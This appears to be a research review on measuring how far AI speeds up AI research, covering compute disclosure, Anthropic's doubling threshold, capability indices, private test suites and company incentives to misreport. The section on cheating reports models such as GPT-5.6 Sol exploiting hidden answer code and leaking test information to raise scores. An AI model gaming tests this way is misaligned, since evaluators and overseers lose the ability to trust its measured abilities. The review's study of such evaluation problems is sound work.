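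No leading developer appears to have published a full breakdown of its computing, computing's share of its research spending, or its number of experiments per unit of computing. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, but that was before agents did much research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of the total computing, including rented chips, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use for research, training and inference. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

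### How hard the figures are to distort

Spending and total computing are probably the hardest figures to falsify. Companies need accurate records of computing to plan their work and pay their bills, and developers can't train a model on a company's accounts as they can on a benchmark. Experiment counts are the easiest to inflate, because an agent can divide one job into a hundred or launch small runs all night. The correction for value can also be manipulated, because researchers could claim to be unsure about results they expected.

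A company can distort the breakdown of its computing use more easily than the total. It could, for example, label a project as safety research when the project improves both safety and capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, because companies might redescribe their projects to avoid the label. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about misclassified research and about computing outside the company's own records. They warn that both can occur without outright lying.

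Confidentiality makes such choices hard to detect. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of computing use as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much computing a company has and how productive its research is. They suggest confidential reports to governments. If the public gets only percentages, it has to trust the company's categories. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors would have to check the claimed breakdown and look for hidden computing. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks.

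If these measures become targets, their effect on companies depends on what outsiders reward. A company praised for high throughput would have a reason to speed up its research, while one praised for spending less computing on capabilities might slow down. But limiting computing does not limit progress to the same extent. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently. If so, a company could report the same amount of computing every month while its models improved faster and faster.

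## The pace of AI progress as a measure

Code counts, usage logs and experiment records describe the work that goes into AI research. Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. If AI speeds up research, they should improve faster than before, however much code the company's staff produce. Useless work doesn't raise this measure, because it doesn't make the next model better. However, it is hard to measure improvement on a consistent scale and then work out how much of any acceleration AI caused.

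### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress attributable to AI. One unusually good model is not enough, because the doubling has to last. As Kwa points out, it also doesn't count if Anthropic progresses faster by buying more chips.

During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly reported that it had not reached this threshold. In April it described the acceleration from Claude Mythos Preview as "well short" of a doubling and concentrated in engineering, with less effect on research judgement. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.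 In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's effect on its research as "in line with current trends", and three weeks later it wrote in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the August report gave a less reassuring picture, with Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

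In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi).

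Four days after METR's review, Anthropic announced its next models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed this decision because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly three times as fast.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because they know the threshold and Anthropic's verdicts but little about how Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met. Kwa could not assess Anthropic's April estimate because the method wasn't public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, METR remained uncertain, because much of it had several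 plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

Without Anthropic's method, outsiders can make a rough estimate from researcher uplift. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

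overall speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (computing growth)^0.45

The labour speedup is researcher uplift, and computing growth is the factor by which computing power for research has increased. To isolate the effect of AI tools, one holds computing power fixed, so the second term is 1. The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output then gives:

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

By the same formula, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.52.

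The exponents are rough guesses, and other formulas give different answers. Redwood Research's formula for Mythos Preview, for instance, applied the same exponent to only two-thirds of progress. An older post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, attributed two-fifths of progress to software and reduced the gain from faster researchers by a quarter to allow for limited computing power. An uplift of 3 would then give an overall speedup of:

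⅖ × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + ⅗ = 1.6

The post also suggested taking the square root of the labour speedup as a starting guess. The table compares these methods with Anthropic's estimate.

| Method | Overall speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Formula used by Kwa | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| Square root | 1.68 | 4 |
| Older formula, with the reduction fixed at a quarter | 1.55 | 4.3 |
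| Redwood Research's formula for Mythos Preview | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview | Not published | About 40 |

The outside methods give roughly similar figures, and Anthropic's is at least seven times as high as any of them. If Anthropic is right, researcher uplift could rise greatly and still be below the threshold.

### Does a doubling come too late as a warning?

Kwa worries that the threshold responds too weakly to changes in researchers' productivity. Under his formula, raising uplift by 10% raises the overall speedup by only about 5%. He thinks an uplift of 3.5 would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. By the time Anthropic reached the threshold, its research would already look very different.

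Requiring the doubling to be sustained adds further delay. Suppose uplift doubles every six months, and Anthropic needs six months of data to confirm a doubling. Progress reaches double speed when uplift is 3.5. Six months later, when Anthropic can confirm this, uplift is 7 and progress is 2.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. Progress would reach a threshold of 1.5 times at an uplift of 2.1, about four and a half months before it doubled. The lower threshold would give more time to prepare, but the smaller speedup would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation.

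The threshold also leaves out growth in computing power, which Kwa says is tripling every year. In his formula this alone raises research input by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.52, the formula would give:

3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 ≈ 5.1

Kwa concludes that research could be 5.1 times faster by the time Anthropic reached its threshold. But if discoveries become harder to make, a company needs ever more input to maintain its old pace, so progress in its models would probably speed up by less than that. The speed of that progress matters to society whether it comes from AI tools or more chips. A threshold that counts only AI's contribution could miss a dangerous acceleration caused by both.

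### The slope of a capability index

To measure the pace directly, researchers need a score that doesn't saturate as quickly as a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd. It includes easy benchmarks that distinguish between weak models and hard benchmarks that distinguish between strong models, so researchers can place old and new models on one scale. The pace is the slope of ECI scores over time, in points per year, and Epoch AI believes that it increased in early 2024.

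The size of a point is partly conventional. If a company's yearly models score 100, 110, 120 and 130, they show a steady gain of 10 points a year. A different way of combining the tests might give the last model 140. The models would still rank in the same order, but progress would seem to have doubled in the final year. A claim that progress has doubled therefore depends on the scale as well as the models.

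Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which also draws on internal benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that AECI gives more weight to coding and work by agents, while Epoch AI's version depends more on mathematics for the strongest models. He would watch AECI most closely, because he considers coding by agents more important for speeding up AI research.

On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its older models and another to its newer ones, and the ratio of the slopes depended heavily on where the second line began. When it began at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it began one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3.

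A single new model can't settle such a question. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. For two models released two months apart, the standard error of the slope is:

√2 × 1.5 / (2/12) ≈ 12.7 points a year

That is almost as large as the difference between the old pace of 15.5 points and a doubled pace of 31. With six months between the models, it falls to 4.2, which is small enough to detect a doubling. The measure therefore needs several months between models, or more models.

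Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that these estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so they were not independent measurements. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so its model could be a large jump for Anthropic and still be on trend for the industry. He considered a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on Anthropic's old trend.

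By November the evidence for an acceleration was stronger. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. thezvi observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders who calculate the slope from public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months after the company could.

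The result surprised people who had estimated the speedup from researcher uplift. In the spring, Todd had converted an uplift of 1.6 into an overall speedup of about 1.2. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. But staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, which Kwa's formula would convert into an overall speedup of 3.9. Staff may have exaggerated, which would explain some of the gap between 3.9 and 1.9, but the formula may also give labour too much weight. The slope also covers a whole year, and staff had weaker models for most of it.

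### Algorithmic efficiency

A company can make a better model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the level of performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Researchers usually track it as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model to that level takes a third as much computing power as it did last year, efficiency has tripled. Chan and colleagues include this measure among the fourteen metrics they propose. Unlike the slope of an index, it does not rise just because a company buys more chips for training.

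Estimates of the pace of AI progress are very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved by a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The data are therefore compatible with halving every 14 months and with halving every seven, which is twice as fast. A change in pace would be easier to detect than these figures suggest if the estimates had the same errors every year, but researchers can't assume that they do.

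The result also depends on the size of the models being compared, as in the example of the transformer and the LSTM. Testing old methods at full scale would avoid this problem, but it would take computing power that companies would rather use for new models.

### When faster progress sustains itself

AI progress can become twice as fast without becoming self-reinforcing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) examines this difference. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's coauthors, explain that they wanted to know whether the rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years is likely to accelerate.

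Cunningham and colleagues represent AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, better models make research more productive, the research produces better algorithms, and the algorithms produce better models. Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. They show that the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

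Suppose models that are 1% better raise research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes the next models 0.8% better. The product of these two elasticities is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero and adding up to about 16.7%. If the product were 0.9, the total would be 100%, and if it were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last. A small increase in one elasticity therefore matters much more when the product is already close to 1.

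Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also lists figures that AI companies could measure and share to improve the estimate.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model to show why the pace alone is not enough to tell whether growth is self-sustaining. The paper defines a *recursive reproduction number*, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. In the simplest version of the model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing this number. Rising difficulty can also end a period of self-amplification. A doubling therefore doesn't prove that self-sustaining growth has begun,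 and such growth can begin without one.

To tell the cases apart, the paper suggests measuring how much each improvement helps the next round of research, how well it carries over to the next model, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Companies would have to provide most of this information. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

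### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Computing power and staff have grown along with the use of AI, so faster progress can have several causes. The old trend may already reflect steady growth in these inputs, and then only a change in their growth would help explain an acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause at Anthropic, but the cause could have been more computing for experiments, better researchers or one very good idea.

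New training methods can also speed up progress for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's estimates, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. The faster trend began when AI tools were much weaker, so acceleration alone is not good evidence that AI is doing the research.

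For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. By October, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. But AI's own contribution could still be well below the full 1.9-fold pace. If AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.45 times as fast as before. With the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 1.9. Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold, depending on the slope and AI's share of the acceleration.

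The estimate can be too low if the baseline period already includes AI use. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025, when its researchers were already using AI. If AI had made research 10% faster in that earlier period, a further 1.9-fold acceleration due entirely to AI would make research 2.09 times as fast as it would be without AI. A company therefore needs to specify its baseline before it can say whether AI has more than doubled its pace of research.

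### An index built from benchmarks

A capability index is harder to inflate than a single benchmark, because cheating on one test out of 37 changes the total only slightly. But many of the tests measure similar skills, so a developer that trains heavily on short coding tasks with clear answers can raise several scores at once. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Progress on vague, long-running research could be slower. If so, the doubled slope would be accurate for the tests but would overstate how much progress in AI's wider abilities has sped up.

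Keeping a benchmark internal prevents other developers from training on the answers, but the company that owns it still can. The company also decides which tests to include, when to retire old ones, and where the new trend begins. As with an automation index, fixing these choices in advance would make it harder for the company to influence the result.

Todd prefers revenue as a measure of progress because customers have to pay for the result, which makes it harder to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt a product. The acceleration may also result from adding companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so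 total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster than before.

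## Private test suites

A *held-out suite* is a set of test tasks that the tester keeps secret so that developers can't train on them, as they could with a public benchmark. Running one takes little longer than running a public benchmark, so it could give a warning much sooner than a trial could. How well it resists optimization depends on who can see the tasks and how often the tester uses them.

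### How testers keep tasks secret

FrontierMath is a mathematics test of original problems that expert mathematicians write and check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test has 338 problems. Only 12 are public, and scores normally come from the private ones. The model answers each problem with a short program, so a computer can check the result.

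However, OpenAI has seen most of the problems. It commissioned and owns the core 300, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also has the solutions, except for about fifty that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to an Epoch AI statement in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Holding back only the solutions gives limited protection, because a company that has the problems could pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

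ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests models on puzzles that require abstract reasoning. It tests the leading companies' models on a set of puzzles it calls semi-private. These models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there, and it requires the companies to agree not to keep them. It still expects some leakage over time and releases a new version of the test about once a year.

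ARC Prize also has a fully private set of puzzles, on which it runs competitors' programs without internet access. This rules out models such as GPT and Claude, so the best-protected puzzles can't test the models that matter most for AI research. The semi-private set can't always be used either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 on its hidden puzzles because Anthropic required some data from the model's use to be retained.

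*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a coding test from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 software projects. Eleven projects supply the public problems, and twelve supply problems that Scale AI holds back. The other eighteen belong to young companies that let Scale AI use their private code. Scale AI publishes models' scores on these companies' problems, but not the problems themselves. A model is unlikely to have seen this code in training unless the companies' programmers had shared it with an AI tool.

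Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the test. Public tasks have errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a model could not score above about 70% without cheating, and its score would level off even if its ability kept growing.

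### Tests that resemble AI research

These three suites show how to keep tasks secret, but none of them tests AI research as a whole. METR has used its own tasks to judge whether models could automate AI research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calculates its time horizons from these tasks. Some of them are public, so the suite is only partly held out.

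Anthropic has a test closer to its own work. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

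Anthropic warns that these figures do not measure speedups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. If the starting code took 52 minutes to run, a skilled person would get it down to 13 minutes in a day, and Mythos Preview would get it down to one minute. Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code that trains its real models, so Claude might make that code only slightly faster. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models start from the same code.

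Anthropic's test is private only from outsiders. Anthropic trains the model, owns the test, runs it at every release and knows exactly what earns a high score. Nothing in the design stops Anthropic from training Claude on similar exercises, and it has a good reason to do so even if nobody reads the score, because faster training code saves it money.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly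 to full-scale models. Like the training-code test, the experiment shows how good Claude is at research when it can use a score to track its progress.

### Choosing a better next step

Anthropic tried to test research judgement by comparing the next steps suggested by Claude models with those of its researchers. It looked through work sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher went off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The win rate of Anthropic's best model against the researchers rose from 51% with Claude Opus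 4.5 to 64% with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic picked the moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so Mythos Preview could win with a sensible suggestion, without having better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give an idea of what a fair sample might show. If a share *p* of all moments were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the model would win this often:

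0.64*p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

This reaches 50% only when *p* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to take a wrong turn at more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model outperformed them. The true share is surely much lower, though many real decisions probably fall between the two sets.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent, so the 13-point gain is only just distinguishable from chance. The judge may also favour steps similar to those it would have taken.

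### Unpublished papers as a test

Researchers who have answered a question but not yet published the answer already have a secret test task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

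Each paper's authors wrote down its central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics chips and full web access to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded the results as they would any submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent-written paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

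The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents failed at the next stage, where they rejected their most ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data and, when those failed, argued that no such method could work. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later did. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more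 than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their choice of software had limited Claude's performance. This agent spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could explain slightly low grades, but probably not a 1 and a 2. The small sample is a more serious limitation, and both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

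It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much leading developers rely on it. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, the training-code test may be better evidence about the pace of research than two rejected papers are. But if progress is held back by the difficulty of choosing a direction, Anthropic's 52-fold result is weak evidence of how fast research can go.

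Unpublished work is useful as a test because the questions are real, the answers are not on the web, and the people who know most about each question can judge the result. Conference reviewers are a weaker check. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

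But each question stays secret only until its paper comes out, and one of the two papers is already public. Tests on fifty papers would cost $150,000 in model use, which a government could easily afford. It would be much harder to find fifty research groups willing to hand over unpublished work and spend days reviewing an AI's version of it. Since every round needs new questions, a rise in grades could also mean the new questions were easier. AI companies have plenty of unpublished research and could run larger tests, but outsiders would have to trust the companies' choice of questions and graders.

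### Raising a score without seeing the tasks

Keeping a test private doesn't stop a developer from training on practice tasks that resemble it. The NVIDIA team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, with a score of 24%, trained a small model partly on artificial puzzles. This is legitimate in a competition, but it could corrupt a measure of AI research.

Scores also reveal information about the hidden test. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four competitions had used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. If someone submits 100 versions of a program, each of which would solve half of all such puzzles, the best version will probably score about 62% by luck. That person then knows which version suits these particular puzzles, despite never having seen them.

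To reduce the problem, ARC Prize planned one hidden set for scores during a competition and another for the final result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the sets now in use, which have 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the score no later than 30 days after release, which makes a bad result harder to hide. A company could still test several versions and release only the best one, but ARC Prize decides which models it tests.

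Hidden tests saturate as well. Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic had already turned to a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6 after its automated tests saturated. Harder tasks take longer to prepare. To calibrate a task that takes a skilled person a month, METR would have to pay people for months of work or rely on estimates.

### When the model cheats

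A model can also cheat while taking a test. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

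METR had three ways to score these attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the way cheating is counted determines whether these tasks are beyond the model's horizon, at it or well within it.

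None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. When METR left such attempts out, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than a year of nonstop work.

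METR considered none of the figures robust, so the suite that was supposed to give independent evidence could not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. METR still judged that it would not, mainly because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Other tests have had the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cheating is not always easy to distinguish from research. On one of FrontierMath's hardest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have avoided much of the intended work by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't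 know about, which a mathematician would deserve credit for doing.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, though several colleagues had expected the agents to pick out favourable results. Human experts were the final judges, so the agents also had no hidden scoring program to exploit.

### Comparing public and private scores

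If a test has both public and private tasks, a tester can compare a model's scores on the two. A model that has memorized public answers should do worse on the private tasks. But private sets are usually small, so chance alone can produce a large gap.

Suppose a test has 200 public and 50 private tasks of equal difficulty, and the model's true success rate is 60% on both. The standard error of the gap is:

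√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/200 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.077

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a threshold for significance of about 15 percentage points. A model could score 65% on the public tasks and 51% on the private ones without having memorized anything. The true gap would have to be about 22 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting memorization. Adding public tasks would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the threshold at nearly 14 points. Using 200 private tasks would lower it to under 10.

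Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides a real example. It compares the 237 main problems for which OpenAI had solutions with the 53 for which it did not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. This 10-point gap is below the threshold for groups of this size, which is again about 15 points, and Epoch AI did not consider it significant.

On the hardest problems, by contrast, OpenAI's models did better on the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* called "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the result doesn't rule out over-fitting, because the unseen problems may have been easier, which could hide some memorization of the others.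 Epoch AI could check this by looking at models from companies that had seen neither group. If those models also did much better on the 20 problems, that would show the 20 were easier.

When ARC Prize checks outside programs, it allows for differences in difficulty between its public and semi-private puzzles by accepting a score gap of up to 10 points on the first version of its test, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The 3-point limit is very strict. With 120 puzzles in each set and scores around 75%, chance would produce a larger gap more than half the time if the puzzles were drawn at random, though ARC Prize reduces this noise by matching the sets for difficulty. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a program scored 76.1% on the public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The paper takes this as a sign of limited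 overfitting, but a gap that small is weak evidence either way.

A narrowing gap between public and private scores can mean that the private tasks have leaked, so ARC Prize watches for it. The gap doesn't reveal training on similar tasks, which raises both scores equally. To detect a leak, a tester could write new private tasks after the developer has finished training a model, then compare the model's scores on the old and new private sets. With 50 tasks in each set and scores near 60%, a drop would have to be at least about 19 points to stand out from chance.

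## Who reports the numbers and who checks them

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that do the research. Even if nobody can train a model on a measure, the company chooses how to define it, what period it covers and whether to publish the result. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access, but on very different terms. Little of the evaluators' work at OpenAI concerns the speed of research.

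### Reasons to report a high or a low figure

As Chan and colleagues note, AI companies now sell many tools that automate software engineering, so a company that reports a high figure for its own engineers' use of AI is also advertising its products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Companies use such calls to persuade investors that their spending will pay off. There is no reason to think the figure was wrong, but Alphabet would have been less likely to volunteer a low one.

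Companies can have other reasons to publish a high figure. Ghaffary reports that when Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its research and development, it said the public needed more information about AI systems that help build themselves. Five days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation and slower development. The 26% figure supported his argument and also made Claude look useful.

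Companies have an incentive to report low figures, because a low figure can spare them extra precautions. OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" threshold for models that help researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's policy recommends high security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. Anthropic had this incentive when it surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, because the answers helped decide whether stricter safeguards applied, although METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. According to Chan and colleagues, individual researchers may also protect their reputations by understating AI's part in important decisions.

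These incentives mostly apply to different quantities, so they don't cancel out. Companies advertise the extent of automation, such as the share of code that AI writes. Their safety thresholds usually concern how much AI speeds up research or whether it could replace staff. A company can therefore publish a high share of AI-written code and a low speedup, and both figures may be accurate.

Voluntary reporting can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose five companies have overall research speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8, an average of 1.4. If only the two fastest publish, to attract customers, the public sees an average of 1.7. If only the other three publish, because a speedup above 1.5 would bring the two fastest new safety duties, the public sees an average of 1.2.

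### METR's review of the February risk report

An outside reviewer can see more than the published figures. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement. It included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the staff survey's questions. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

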